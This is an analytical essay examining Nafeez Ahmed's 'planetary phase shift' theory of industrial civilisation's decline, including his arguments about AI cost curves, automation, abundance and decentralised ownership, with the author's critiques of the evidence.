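# Nafeez Ahmed on AI and the renewal of civilisation after the industrial age

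## What does Ahmed mean by a planetary phase shift?

Nafeez Ahmed is a British investigative journalist and systems theorist who studies how economies, climates, energy supplies and governments affect one another. "Planetary phase shift" is his term for a change he believes is now under way in all of them. In his view, industrial civilisation, which runs on fossil fuels, is reaching the end of its life, and the troubles in energy, food, finance and politics are symptoms of that decline. He expects civilisation either to collapse or to reorganise into something new, with cheap clean energy, less central control and an economy that stays within ecological limits.

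Ahmed has worked on the idea through several projects with similar names. He wrote a column for VICE called System Shift and founded a consultancy called System Shift Lab. At RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts when new technologies will displace old ones, he ran research communications and was research editor of its main climate report. He and Divyesh Desai, a former Shell executive, announced in *Age of Transformation Evolves* that Desai had become co-leader of Ahmed's newsletter, Age of Transformation. The newsletter still had that name on 6 March 2026, when it published Ahmed's *The Last Empire* (2026). It has since been renamed Phase Shift, which is also the title of a forthcoming book. Ahmed announced its move from the publishing platform Ghost to another, Beehiiv, in *Something is ending. Something better is beginning*.

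The fullest statement of the theory is Ahmed (2024), *“Planetary phase shift” as a new systems framework*, a paper in the futures studies journal *Foresight*. Early that year he had posted a draft for comment, titled *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*. Ahmed writes in *The Planetary Phase Shift* that the paper came out in November after several revisions under double-blind peer review. Long extracts from the published text in P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization* include more than the draft did about uncertainty and how new technologies could go wrong.

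### The adaptive cycle

The theory starts in ecology. C. S. Holling, an ecologist who studied forests and animal populations, described a four-stage pattern of change called the adaptive cycle. Ahmed explains the stages using a forest as an example.

In the growth stage, new trees spread quickly over cleared ground, using whatever resources they find. As the vegetation thickens, growth slows and the forest enters the conservation stage, settling into a stable form closely adapted to a narrow range of conditions. It becomes efficient by losing resilience, though the loss isn't obvious at first. Eventually the conditions change, through a fire for example, and the forest can't adjust. It falls back to a simpler state and releases its stored energy and materials, which is why Holling called this stage release. In the last stage, reorganisation, new mixtures of species take root among the remains,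 and growth can begin again.

Ecologists call the first two stages the front loop and the last two the back loop. The front loop is slow and fairly predictable, while the back loop is fast and is when the system's future is most open. Cycles also sit inside larger cycles, so a small experiment can start a wider recovery and a local failure can spread. Ahmed's example of a spreading failure is Syria, whose collapse sent refugees into many other countries.

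### What a phase transition adds

A system that has broken down may grow back much as it was or turn into something else. The adaptive cycle alone doesn't explain which will happen, so Ahmed adds the idea of a phase transition, borrowed from physics. A phase transition is a sharp change in how a system is organised, caused by changing outside conditions. As water cools, for example, it stays liquid until it reaches a threshold, then becomes ice, which behaves by different rules. Ahmed thinks societies have such thresholds too. Feedback loops return a society to its existing state after each disturbance, until accumulated stress overwhelms them.

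The core of Ahmed's theory is that the birth of a new adaptive cycle is a phase transition, and that a large system goes through one when all its component systems do so at the same time. He therefore has to list the component systems of industrial civilisation and show that each of them is changing state.

*Rethinking Humanity*, a 2020 RethinkX report by James Arbib and Tony Seba, divides a civilisation into two systems. The production system covers the five sectors through which people provide for themselves: energy, transport, food, materials and information. The organising system is everything a society uses to run those sectors, including its government, economic rules, beliefs and values. In *The End of Scarcity?*, Ahmed compares the production system to hardware and the organising system to software.

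With the printing press, a change in the production system made a new organising system possible, which then allowed production to change much further. Before about 1450, church and state largely controlled written knowledge in Europe because manuscripts were slow and expensive to make. Gutenberg's first paper Bibles cost about a tenth as much as a manuscript, and within decades the manuscript trade was obsolete. Cheap books spread ideas that contributed to the Reformation, the scientific revolution and eventually democracy and free markets. Ahmed argues that medieval forms of government could never have managed industrial production.

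Ahmed adopts this account only in part, complaining that Arbib and Seba leave out European imperialism. Profits from slavery and colonial textiles helped to pay for the industrial revolution, and ideals of liberty also travelled from colonised peoples to the imperial capitals. I think the correction matters for the rest of the theory because it makes the printing press one of several causes of the industrial age, rather than the only one.

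### Between release and reorganisation

Ahmed dates the growth stage of industrial civilisation from around the fifteenth century, with growth accelerating steeply once the industrial revolution began. The conservation stage came after 1945, during the long boom and the confident period that followed, when Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy and capitalism were the end point of history. The release stage began around 2000, as crises once confined to one region or sector started to overlap across the world.

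Much of the evidence for release concerns energy. Energy return on investment is the amount of energy a fuel yields for each unit of energy spent getting it. Ahmed reports that this figure peaked around the 1960s for oil, gas and coal and has since fallen by almost half. He cites modelling by Delannoy and colleagues, who projected in 2021 that by 2030 the oil industry will use about 25% of the energy it produces to keep producing, and about 50% by 2050. Ahmed argues that as the surplus shrinks, economic growth slows, and governments and banks cover the gap with debt. He explains the 2008 financial crash this way. He adds that soil is degrading faster than it renews itself, that the risk of simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions is growing, and that political polarisation has reached record levels in most democracies.

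Ahmed's evidence for reorganisation is mostly about prices. Technologies that displace their rivals tend to get cheaper as producers make more of them, and their adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, then growing very fast, then levelling off. Ahmed cites a 2013 study that found a regular link between falling cost and rising production in 62 technologies. He sees the same pattern today in solar panels, wind turbines, batteries, electric vehicles, precision fermentation (brewing proteins with microbes instead of raising animals) and AI, which he treats as the latest disruption of the information sector. He places the present in the transition from release to reorganisation because the old industries are still breaking down while their replacements are already spreading.

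By Ahmed's definition, the whole system changes phase when every component does, so his published case is incomplete. In the published version, as P2P Foundation reproduces it, he defines the production system by five sectors but examines only four, leaving out materials. In the draft, he claims that all five are in transition, though his paragraph on materials contains no figures.

### Collapse or a new life cycle

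Ahmed argues that the present could end in collapse through a feedback loop, which he first set out in his 2017 book *Failing States, Collapsing Systems*. In this loop, environmental damage and energy shortage destabilise a society. Its government and people respond to the symptoms with repression, war or blaming outsiders, and the original problem gets worse. *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework* applies this to Syria, where a drought from 2006 to 2010 ruined crops and drove people off the land while falling oil production reduced the state's income. Foreign powers then intervened against the insurgency but did nothing about the water shortage, and the war further damaged the country's environment and infrastructure.

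The other outcome is a new adaptive cycle, which Ahmed calls a "postmaterialist" ecological civilisation. People would produce energy, food and goods cheaply, locally and within planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which human activity destabilises the natural systems people depend on. He also describes a hybrid, in which the new technologies arrive but remain under the control of the industrial age's centralised hierarchies. He regards this hybrid as dystopian and prone to collapse, and doesn't expect it to last.

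Technology can't decide between these outcomes, in his view, because it only sets what a society could do. The organising system settles what it actually does. His examples are concrete:

- Building about three times as much solar and wind capacity as demand requires could cut the need for batteries by up to 90%, and batteries are the most expensive part of the system. A badly designed renewable system might deliver less energy at a higher cost and run short of materials.
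- Replacing every petrol car with an electric one could create unsustainable demand for energy and materials. Shared fleets of self-driving taxis and buses might reduce private car ownership by about 90%.
- Precision fermentation uses far less land and water than livestock if it runs on renewable power. If it runs on fossil fuels, it adds to emissions.

Politics can also block the change altogether. In *Will authoritarianism derail the shift to a postmaterialist civilisation?*, the Club of Rome's press release for the paper, Ahmed says the incoming Trump administration could stop humanity from making the shift through its support for fossil fuels and its centralising of power.

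This seems to me the most persuasive part of the theory, and it hardly needs the adaptive cycle. Somebody who had never heard of Holling could accept that the same solar panel does more good under some institutions than under others. Ahmed needs the cycle to support his much bigger claim that the industrial order is bound to end and that choices count most now.

### Is the cycle a law or an analogy?

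Ahmed wants the adaptive cycle to be more than an analogy. In the draft, he says it captures physical processes that work the same way at every scale, from cells to societies. He draws support from archaeologists, who have used the cycle to interpret the histories of the Maya, early farmers in central Europe and native polities in what is now the south-eastern United States. He also cites Sundstrom and Allen (2019) for the claim that researchers can now measure the cycle with thermodynamic indicators, which are based on flows of energy.

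The archaeology is weaker support than it looks. Scholars can describe a society's history in four stages, but they could do the same with almost anything that rises and falls. The evidence would be stronger if somebody had identified a stage in advance and then watched the next one arrive, or had found societies that the cycle doesn't fit and explained why. Ahmed discusses no such cases in the draft. He also doesn't address an important difference between forests and a world civilisation. Ecologists can compare many forests, and a burnt one can regrow from the seeds of its neighbours, but there is only one global industrial civilisation, so there are no others to compare it with or to help it recover.

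The thermodynamic indicators could in principle answer this objection, but in the draft Ahmed cites them without calculating any for industrial civilisation. He relies on proxies such as energy return on investment, which describes a fuel rather than the organisation of a society. His closest approach to a real test is "critical slowing down", in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from each shock. Rye and Jackson (2020) found that recessions had become longer and larger over the past century, which is consistent with this pattern. However, the slowing down that Ahmed presents in the draft is in the British economy, and one country's recessions are weak evidence about the whole planet.

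Stephanie Wakefield, a theorist who had already applied Holling's back loop to the present age, more modestly called the cycle a "heuristic device", an aid to thinking. Ahmed finds this insightful but too loose, and offers his own framework as the scientific grounding it lacks. Yet he warns against using the stages rigidly, and in *The Planetary Phase Shift Framework* he concedes that even the most robust models that couple human and earth systems would struggle to quantify the shift. His dates also vary. In the draft, the peak of the conservation stage runs from the 1970s to 2000, whereas in the published text civilisation enters that stage between 1945 and the 1970s. One passage of the later essay places civilisation in "late conservation" and entering release, while another places it already in release. That much variation is acceptable in an analogy but not in a law, and for now I'd call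 the cycle an analogy with some suggestive measurements attached.

### Could the theory turn out to be wrong?

Collapse and renewal would both confirm the theory, so it is fair to ask what would count against it. Ahmed considers this openness part of the finding, arguing that systems in the back loop are unpredictable. He says the framework is meant to show people where their decisions matter, and to be corrected as new data come in.

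That is a reasonable defence of a planning tool, but it only partly succeeds as a defence of a scientific theory. The theory isn't empty, because it rules out a third future in which industrial civilisation carries on. Ahmed wrote in 2010 that the end of industrial civilisation as we know it, and the coming of a post-carbon society, were inevitable before the end of this century. A prosperous world still running mainly on oil, gas and coal in 2100 would refute that claim. But he has since loosened the timing. In the later essay he leaves open whether the change will take decades or a century, allows for periods of partial stability, and points out that the Western Roman Empire took 300 years to transform.

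The narrower forecasts are easier to check, and one has already failed. Seba predicted in 2014 that the United States would have 20 million solar installations by 2022. Ahmed reports in the draft that it had 3.6 million, and he says Seba's modelling gave too little weight to social and political barriers. That may well be true, but it lets the theory explain either outcome. If a technology spreads on schedule, the production system is changing as predicted, and if it doesn't, the organising system is holding it back. Unless Ahmed says beforehand how much delay he would accept, no missed forecast can count against him. He has proposed a "phase shift index" that would combine energy returns, temperatures, biodiversity, inequality, public trust and the adoption of new technologies, which could serve as a test if he fixed in advance which readings would mean he was wrong.

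The theory has been widely publicised, but published criticism of it is hard to find. Ahmed counts media coverage in 98 countries, and IFLScience's *Human civilization at junction between an evolutionary leap or an authoritarian collapse* described the paper as a "massive effort" of synthesis. An earlier blog post, *Limitarians and cornucopians* (2021), criticised *Rethinking Humanity*, the source of the two-part model of civilisation, and described its authors' think tank as both doomsters and optimists, prone to "techno-optimistic hypes".

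The sharpest dispute is about energy. Rachel Donald, who runs the publication Planet: Critical, has called Ahmed's data "wonky" while defending the thesis that there is "no energy transition", roughly the view that new energy sources add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Ahmed replied in Age of Transformation that her approach contains major errors. The dispute matters to Ahmed's theory because reorganisation requires new industries to displace old ones. If solar and wind keep growing but fossil fuel use does not fall, the energy sector, on which Ahmed rests most of his case, is not going through the transition he describes.

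## How could AI help bring about a different economy?

Ahmed's fullest argument about AI is in his 2023 essay *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*. He argues that civilisation has outgrown its ability to handle information, and that AI is arriving just as this becomes a crisis. He predicts that AI will keep getting cheaper, spread through every industry and eventually do most manual work. Labour would then no longer limit how much an economy can produce, and people could have plenty without depending on wages.

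### Five information disruptions

An information disruption is a change in how people make and share information that is large enough to alter the scale or form of a civilisation. Ahmed counts five, starting with writing, which emerged around 3500 BCE and helped the Sumerians run cities of tens of thousands of people. The printing press followed in the 1400s, the electronic computer in 1945 and the internet later in the twentieth century. AI is the fifth, and the gaps between disruptions have been getting shorter.

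Some of these fit the pattern better than others. Ahmed's evidence for the computer is that the number of children in primary school rose by 500 million between 1945 and 1975, while computers were developing. But hardly any of those children's schools had a computer, and he doesn't explain how computers could have raised enrolment. School building by newly independent countries seems a more likely cause.

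Thanks to the internet, almost anybody can now publish to millions of people, yet Ahmed thinks societies have become no better at making decisions together. A few large platforms dominate the flow of information, rival powers use them as weapons, and people receive far more information than they can make sense of. He concludes that the world is approaching a new scale threshold, a size beyond which a society can't keep growing without better ways of handling information. This time, he argues, people need collective intelligence, the ability to understand their situation and decide well together, and faster networks and more storage won't provide it.

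Ahmed asks whether AI will improve collective decision-making or make it worse, but he leaves the question open. This is a significant gap because the rest of his argument is about costs and labour, and AI could make goods very cheap without helping people make better decisions together.

### What the Santa Fe study found

The scale threshold comes from research at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Ahmed describes a study of over 400 societies which found that civilisations reached an information bottleneck at a certain population. Those that failed to develop something like writing or money then stalled, regressed or collapsed.

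Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) found something narrower in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. They used Seshat, a database of past societies coded century by century. Their sample covered 285 polities, from villages to empires, in 30 regions, giving 414 data points. Ahmed's number may come from publicity for the study, since Washington State University's *Information drove development of early states* gives a figure of more than 400 for the database.

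The analysis uses nine scores for each polity. Four measure scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Shin and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between polities. The first component accounts for 77% of the variation and roughly measures overall complexity, because all nine scores rise along it. The second accounts for only 6%. It rises when writing, money and texts develop faster than population and territory, and falls when they develop more slowly.

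When the researchers plotted the average of the second component against the first, they got a zigzag. Among the simplest polities, size grows faster than the ability to handle information. At what they call the Scale Threshold, this reverses, and writing, money and texts develop faster than size grows. After a later point, the Information Threshold, size again grows faster. In a 2022 follow-up, *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert put the first threshold at roughly 23,000 to 48,000 people and the second at 87,000 to 300,000.

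This supports a link between the size of early states and their ability to keep records. Exceptions include the Inca state at Cuzco, which became very large while scoring low on information, although Seshat's coding may undervalue its knotted-cord records. Ahmed's claim about collapse has much weaker support. Shin and colleagues only ask whether poor information processing might explain some collapses, and say Seshat is too small to settle it. Kohler and colleagues call the whole model "tentative" and hadn't yet tested whether societies without writing grew more slowly as they neared the threshold.

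The order of events also fits poorly with Ahmed's claim that information is one of the prime motors of history. In this sample, polities generally grew first and developed better records once they were big enough to benefit from them and to pay for scribes, schools and archives.

None of this supports a claim about AI. The data for each region end just before its industrial revolution, so they include no societies with computers. The scores mostly concern records and transactions, whereas Ahmed says today's bottleneck is different. Most damagingly, Kohler and colleagues suggest that a society past the Information Threshold can grow more or less without limit, and their model has no further threshold for the modern world to reach. Ahmed may still be right that modern societies handle information badly, but he needs evidence from modern societies to show it.

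### From falling costs to mass adoption

Ahmed bases his confidence that AI will spread on a forecasting method developed by Tony Seba, who co-wrote *Rethinking Humanity*. Seba looks at a new technology's cost curve, which shows how its cost changes over time. Investment, research, larger factories and experience reinforce one another, so costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each year. According to Seba, when the new product becomes ten times cheaper than the old one, adoption accelerates and the new product replaces the old one.

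Suppose the new product costs *C* today, the old one costs *P*, and the new one gets cheaper by a fraction *r* each year. The disruption should come after *t* years, where *C* × (1 − *r*)^*t* = *P*/10. If the two products cost the same now and the new one halves in price every year, that takes a little over three years. If its price falls by only 20% a year, it takes about ten.

For AI, Ahmed uses figures from ARK Invest, an American investment firm. ARK estimated that training a model to match the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of roughly 70% a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $30 in 2030 ($450,000 × 0.3^8).

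The result depends heavily on the rate. The cost in 2030 would be about $295 if it fell by 60% a year, and about $1,760 if it fell by 50%. The projection covers eight years, but the prices Ahmed quotes cover only two.

A bigger problem is that Ahmed never gives a value for *P*. He doesn't say what a GPT-3-level model is supposed to replace or what people currently pay for that, and a model only as capable as one from 2020 may not replace much, even if it is very cheap. His figures therefore show AI getting cheaper, but not when it will displace anything, which is what Seba's method is meant to predict.

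The cost of running models is a better guide to adoption, and it has fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for instance, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. ARK forecast a slower fall of 70% a year, or 3.3-fold, but for the cost of training, so the 2030 forecast remains untested.

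Roodman and Bye also found that the fall in cost slows down. When AI first reaches a level of performance, the cost of that level drops at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold, which is still very fast. A forecaster who extends the trend from the first couple of years for another eight will therefore probably be too optimistic.

Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. The index roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased the amount of text used per task faster than the price of text fell. Estimates also vary from one test to another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which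 the cost of passing fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

Zhu's price per task is the most relevant of these to Ahmed's argument, since an employer choosing between a worker and a machine compares the cost of finished work. AI of a fixed ability is clearly getting cheaper, but it's much less clear that the price of the work people buy from it is falling anywhere near 13-fold a year.

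In *The End of Scarcity?*, written after October 2024, Ahmed explains cost curves in physical terms. He treats price as an imperfect proxy for how efficiently a technology uses matter and energy, so a technology that is ten times cheaper is about ten times more efficient. This proxy works badly for AI. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are also covering AI companies' losses. Either can change prices without changing the energy a model uses.

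### Effects on energy, transport, food and materials

Ahmed expects cheap AI to speed up changes already under way in the rest of the production system. AI can predict sunshine, wind and energy demand more accurately, so grid operators waste less electricity and spend less on managing the flow between generators, batteries and consumers. Materials researchers can use it to narrow millions of candidate substances down to hundreds or even tens worth testing. Manufacturers can also use it to run supply chains, predict when machines need maintenance and improve 3D printing.

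These uses are plausible, but Ahmed mostly describes what AI could do, without estimating how much it would save. He does give dates for transport, food and robots.

Ahmed bases his transport forecast on a 2019 finding by the entrepreneur Edwin Olson that the performance of self-driving cars was doubling every 16 months. At that rate, full autonomy would arrive around 2035. Ahmed moves the date to the early 2030s because AI is improving exponentially. But self-driving cars already run on AI, so Olson's trend must include some of that improvement, and Ahmed may be counting it twice. Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2025, which is encouraging for the forecast, though a service limited to chosen areas falls well short of a car that can drive anywhere.

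In food, AI can test thousands of combinations of yeast to find those that produce more protein. Ahmed reports that the cost of precision fermentation fell from $1 million per kilogram in 2000 to $100. He repeats a RethinkX prediction that it would reach about $10 by 2025, which would compete with dairy farming. If $100 was still the price when he wrote in 2023, it had to fall by 68% a year, about twice the average rate since 2000. He even suggested that AI could disrupt animal farming well ahead of a RethinkX forecast that the dairy industry could collapse by 2030. He seems to retreat from this timeline without saying so in *The End of Scarcity?*, where he expects rapid adoption of these foods in the 2030s and doesn't mention the $10 target.

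The date has also passed for ARK's forecast that industrial robots would become 50 to 60% cheaper by 2025. In his later essay, Ahmed still describes robots as improving along cost curves, but he gives no price to compare with the forecast. Neither 2025 target should count as a success for the method until somebody checks it against actual prices.

More importantly, Ahmed says in the later essay that rapid progress in AI will only be feasible with a greatly enlarged renewable energy system. In 2023 he mainly described AI helping the energy transition, but he now sees each as depending on the other. AI could lower the cost of clean power, which could then run more AI. This could also go wrong if data centres need electricity before the new system is ready.

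The AI boom can make other investment harder too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that prices had risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, writes that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which discourages investment in areas like housing. Higher rates could also discourage investment in wind and solar farms, because most of their costs come at the start and developers borrow to pay them.

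### Automation and abundance

Ahmed sees uses for self-driving technology beyond transport. A self-driving car has to model its surroundings from sensor data and act on that model, as does a robot in a warehouse or on a building site. He cites Adam Dorr, director of research at RethinkX, who thinks engineers will adapt the technology to many kinds of physical work. On this basis, Ahmed expects automation to start rapidly disrupting manual jobs as early as the late 2030s.

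Ahmed connects the slowdown in economic growth since the 1970s, and the slow growth in labour productivity since the 2008 crash, with the decline of the industrial system. He argues that labour costs are one of the main limits on production, so removing most of them would allow prosperity on an almost inconceivable scale. Households would also produce more of their own energy, food and information, which would blur the line between workers and owners. In his view, who would benefit depends on changes in the organising system.

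The weak step in Ahmed's argument is the move from automating manual work to removing labour as a limit on output. Suppose manual tasks make up half of all working hours and machines take over all of them. If each unit of output still needs as much of the other work as before, output per hour of human work can at most double. Ahmed said in 2023 that it wasn't clear whether AI would replace cognitive and creative workers. On his own assumptions, labour would remain a limit, because the economy would still need those workers.

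Automation also doesn't create more land, minerals or energy, so once labour is plentiful, one of these limits production instead. Ahmed's answer is recycling and very cheap solar power, but this makes abundance depend on the energy transition at least as much as on AI.

### Cognitive work has moved first

In 2023 Ahmed thought there wasn't enough data to forecast AI's effect on cognitive work. He cited a study of one company in which generative AI made novices and lower-skilled workers more productive while doing little for experienced ones. His caution was reasonable at the time, but AI has since advanced quickly at cognitive work.

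Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the company's newest models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

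Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the benchmark are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. A score of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of jobs, but the increase from 2.5% in under eight months makes Ahmed's predicted order look wrong. He expected widespread automation of manual work, beginning with vehicles, and was unsure that cognitive work would follow. Computer-based work is now changing well before the date he gave for manual jobs.

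This error could help his larger argument. If AI can do both cognitive and manual work, human labour limits production much less, and the objection about the other half of working hours is much weaker. Progress towards abundance would then start with software and depend on robots only later.

So far, though, economic statistics show little sign of abundance. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Those figures measure extra spending and leave out any productivity gains, which he calls "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found small effects on productivity and jobs, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

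AI adoption may still be at an early stage. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes a survey in which one in five American workers said AI now does tasks they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports Furman's view that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most others have barely started, and some have become less productive while they learn.

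Furman expects these gains to spread, but he forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5% a year, output per hour doubles in 28 years instead of 47. That would be a big improvement in living standards over a working life, but it would be ordinary economic growth, and people would still need wages.

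## What changes in governance and values does Ahmed call for?

Most people earn their income by selling their labour. If machines eventually do most of the work, the machines' owners will have little reason to buy that labour. Ahmed therefore argues that automation can only go well if societies also change their organising system, including government and values.

### Two futures for AI

In Ahmed's first scenario, the AI version of his dystopian hybrid, today's hierarchies control the technology, so it strengthens the companies and states that already hold power. The people it replaces become a "vast new global underclass". In the second, many households, businesses and communities own the new means of production and run them through networks. People no longer need to do repetitive manual work to survive, so they have more time for science, the arts and leisure.

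Ahmed thinks the first scenario can't last because mass unemployment and extreme inequality would lead to conflict and then collapse. He calls universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, a "band aid" in this scenario because it would prevent an uprising by giving the underclass enough to live on, but would leave the same people owning everything.

If a basic income can prevent an uprising, it removes one of Ahmed's main reasons for expecting the unequal society to collapse. He says only that it is difficult to imagine such a society surviving. Yet very unequal societies have lasted for centuries, including the slave-owning empires in his history of industrialisation. Owners of automated factories would also have less to fear from strikes than owners of older factories.

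His ecological argument is stronger. Even a peaceful unequal society could fail if its owners kept damaging the climate and soils that everybody depends on. But this is an argument against ignoring ecological limits, and it would apply to an equal society too.

Ahmed also treats basic income and shared ownership as competing options, though they could work together. Someone with a secure income could more easily afford a share in a local solar cooperative.

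### Who would own production?

Ahmed wants households and firms to own more of the equipment that provides their energy, food, transport and information. In *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance*, he warns against letting billionaires control clean energy. He wants individuals, households and businesses to own it near where it is produced and to share or trade the power freely, an arrangement he calls an energy commons.

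In *Beyond the Blob*, written in November 2025 about Britain's economy, Ahmed supports an "Energy Bill of Rights", an idea from RethinkX. It would guarantee citizens and communities the legal right to generate, store and trade electricity within technical safety limits. A household with solar panels and a battery could then sell spare power to its neighbours.

A parliament could pass such a law without waiting for the rest of the phase shift, which makes it Ahmed's most practical proposal. But people with the right to generate power would still need money for solar panels, and most tenants can't put panels on their landlord's roof. Without help for people who have no savings or property, the law would mainly benefit homeowners. It also wouldn't stop a billionaire from buying most of the country's wind farms.

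Ahmed offers no equivalent for AI in his 2023 essay, but other writers have proposed some details. *AI as commons* calls for cooperatives that share computing hardware, local registries of AI models and laws that recognise community ownership. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) proposes a federation in which local operators answer to the communities they serve and connect through open protocols, so no company controls the whole system. Users could also take their context with them when they switch AI providers, much as they can keep a phone number when they change carrier.

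Portability, the last of these rules, would cost much less than building community data centres. It would give people some power over AI companies because they could switch to another company without starting again. But Ahmed wants people to become owners themselves, and portability would only let them choose between existing owners.

### Sharing wealth without wages

Ahmed writes that automation would allow societies to distribute wealth in ways that "transcend the wage-labour system", but he doesn't describe a specific way to do this. In the draft of his *Foresight* paper, he calls for "participatory economic structures" but doesn't say who would set them up or how they would pay people.

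Owning solar panels would help households, but it wouldn't replace a lost salary. If a household spends a tenth of its income on energy, free power would let it spend about 11% more on everything else. Households would need to own a share of whatever replaced their jobs, and in an automated economy much of that would be AI.

Some American proposals address this directly. *Notable links* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own close to 50% of AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a much smaller public stake. Either would let people share in AI profits without owning any hardware. But a government that earns money from AI companies might be reluctant to regulate them, although *Notable links* points out that Britain promoted electric cars despite its tax revenue from fossil fuels.

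Another option is to pay the people whose work trains the models. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* describes a memo on this idea that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021. The memo warned that large, centralised companies were using people's work to train AI, concentrating the profits and eventually making that labour obsolete. This warning is close to the first scenario in Ahmed's essay, which came two years later.

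Both approaches share the proceeds of AI while leaving its production centralised. Ahmed might object to them for the same reason he objects to basic income, though a public fund with voting shares would give people some control as well as money.

### From central control to networks

Ahmed also wants to move decisions out of central hierarchies. In the *Foresight* draft, he calls for local ownership and global collaboration on product design, but names no institution or law that would bring them about. In *The End of Scarcity?*, he also calls for political cooperation across borders and urges people to "bravely experiment" with decentralised models, but does not say where to begin.

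Ahmed makes more specific proposals for Britain in *Beyond the Blob*. He calls for city-regions with real autonomy and for development corporations, which are public bodies that would assemble land for building and fund themselves from the rise in its value. He uses the Edinburgh tram to show why local control helps. The phase that central government mainly paid for ran well over budget, while the phase financed locally against future revenue cost notably less per mile. Ahmed attributes this to people controlling costs better when they bear the risk. That is plausible, but the locally financed phase came second, so its managers could also learn from the mistakes of the first.

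Ahmed argues that Britain builds too few homes because about two-thirds of households own theirs, and scarcity keeps prices high. The planning system therefore gives homeowners, the decisive group of voters, what they want. If he is right, though, local autonomy could give homeowners even more power to block new homes or wind farms. A city-region might do better than a village because it includes more renters and commuters, but decentralising power wouldn't by itself stop homeowners from blocking development.

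Ahmed wants many centres of power to experiment "within broad ecological constraints", but a region that cuts its emissions still suffers if others don't cut theirs. Agreeing and enforcing limits across all the regions requires some authority above the network.

### Giving up superabundance to get it

In *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance*, Ahmed calls for new values, arguing that people have to stop treating ever-greater consumption as their main goal if they are to get superabundance. He paradoxically describes this precondition as "giving it up".

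Ahmed reasons that cheap energy and automation give people more power to change the natural world, for better or worse. A society devoted to maximum consumption would use that power to extract more from ecosystems already under strain. He notes that humanity has breached six of nine planetary boundaries. The added damage would eventually destroy the abundance, so only a society that accepts limits could keep it.

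Ahmed estimates that replacing livestock with precision fermentation could free 2.7 billion hectares of land. People could restore forests there to absorb carbon, or they could clear the land for something else.

This is convincing as a claim about keeping abundance, but less so about achieving it, because Ahmed also says that renewables will inevitably outcompete fossil fuels on cost by around mid-century. Cheap energy would then arrive regardless of people's values, though he thinks it would come too late to avoid dangerous climate change.

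Values also need the support of rules. Someone who cares about forests may still buy a product that destroys them if it's cheap and the damage is out of sight. A legal cap on land clearance would restrain even people who don't care. Ahmed proposes no such cap in the *Foresight* draft. The closest he comes to a first step is raising awareness of the phase shift among individuals and institutions.

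He does offer evidence that values are already changing. *The End of Scarcity?* cites a 2024 United Nations poll of 75,000 people in which over 80% wanted stronger climate commitments and 72% wanted to phase out fossil fuels. In a separate survey of 22,000 people in G20 countries, 68% wanted major reforms that put health, wellbeing and nature above material wealth. These are large majorities, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree. Ahmed's explanation of the housing shortage assumes that people vote for their financial interests, and he would need to show why they would behave differently when ecological limits raised their bills.

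### Can AI help people decide together?

Finally, Ahmed wants societies to deploy AI within "frameworks for collective intelligence" based on shared values, so that people decide together what the technology is for. His 2023 essay doesn't name an institution that could do this, but his other work suggests the citizens' assembly, which brings together a cross-section of the public, usually chosen by lottery, to study an issue and make recommendations. According to his website, he was Systems Change Advisor to the Global Citizens' Assembly for COP26, the 2021 United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, and an expert adviser to the assembly for COP30, which the Brazilian government funded.

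Researchers have started to test whether AI can help with this sort of work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised the group's favourite in response to criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together, and the researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people.

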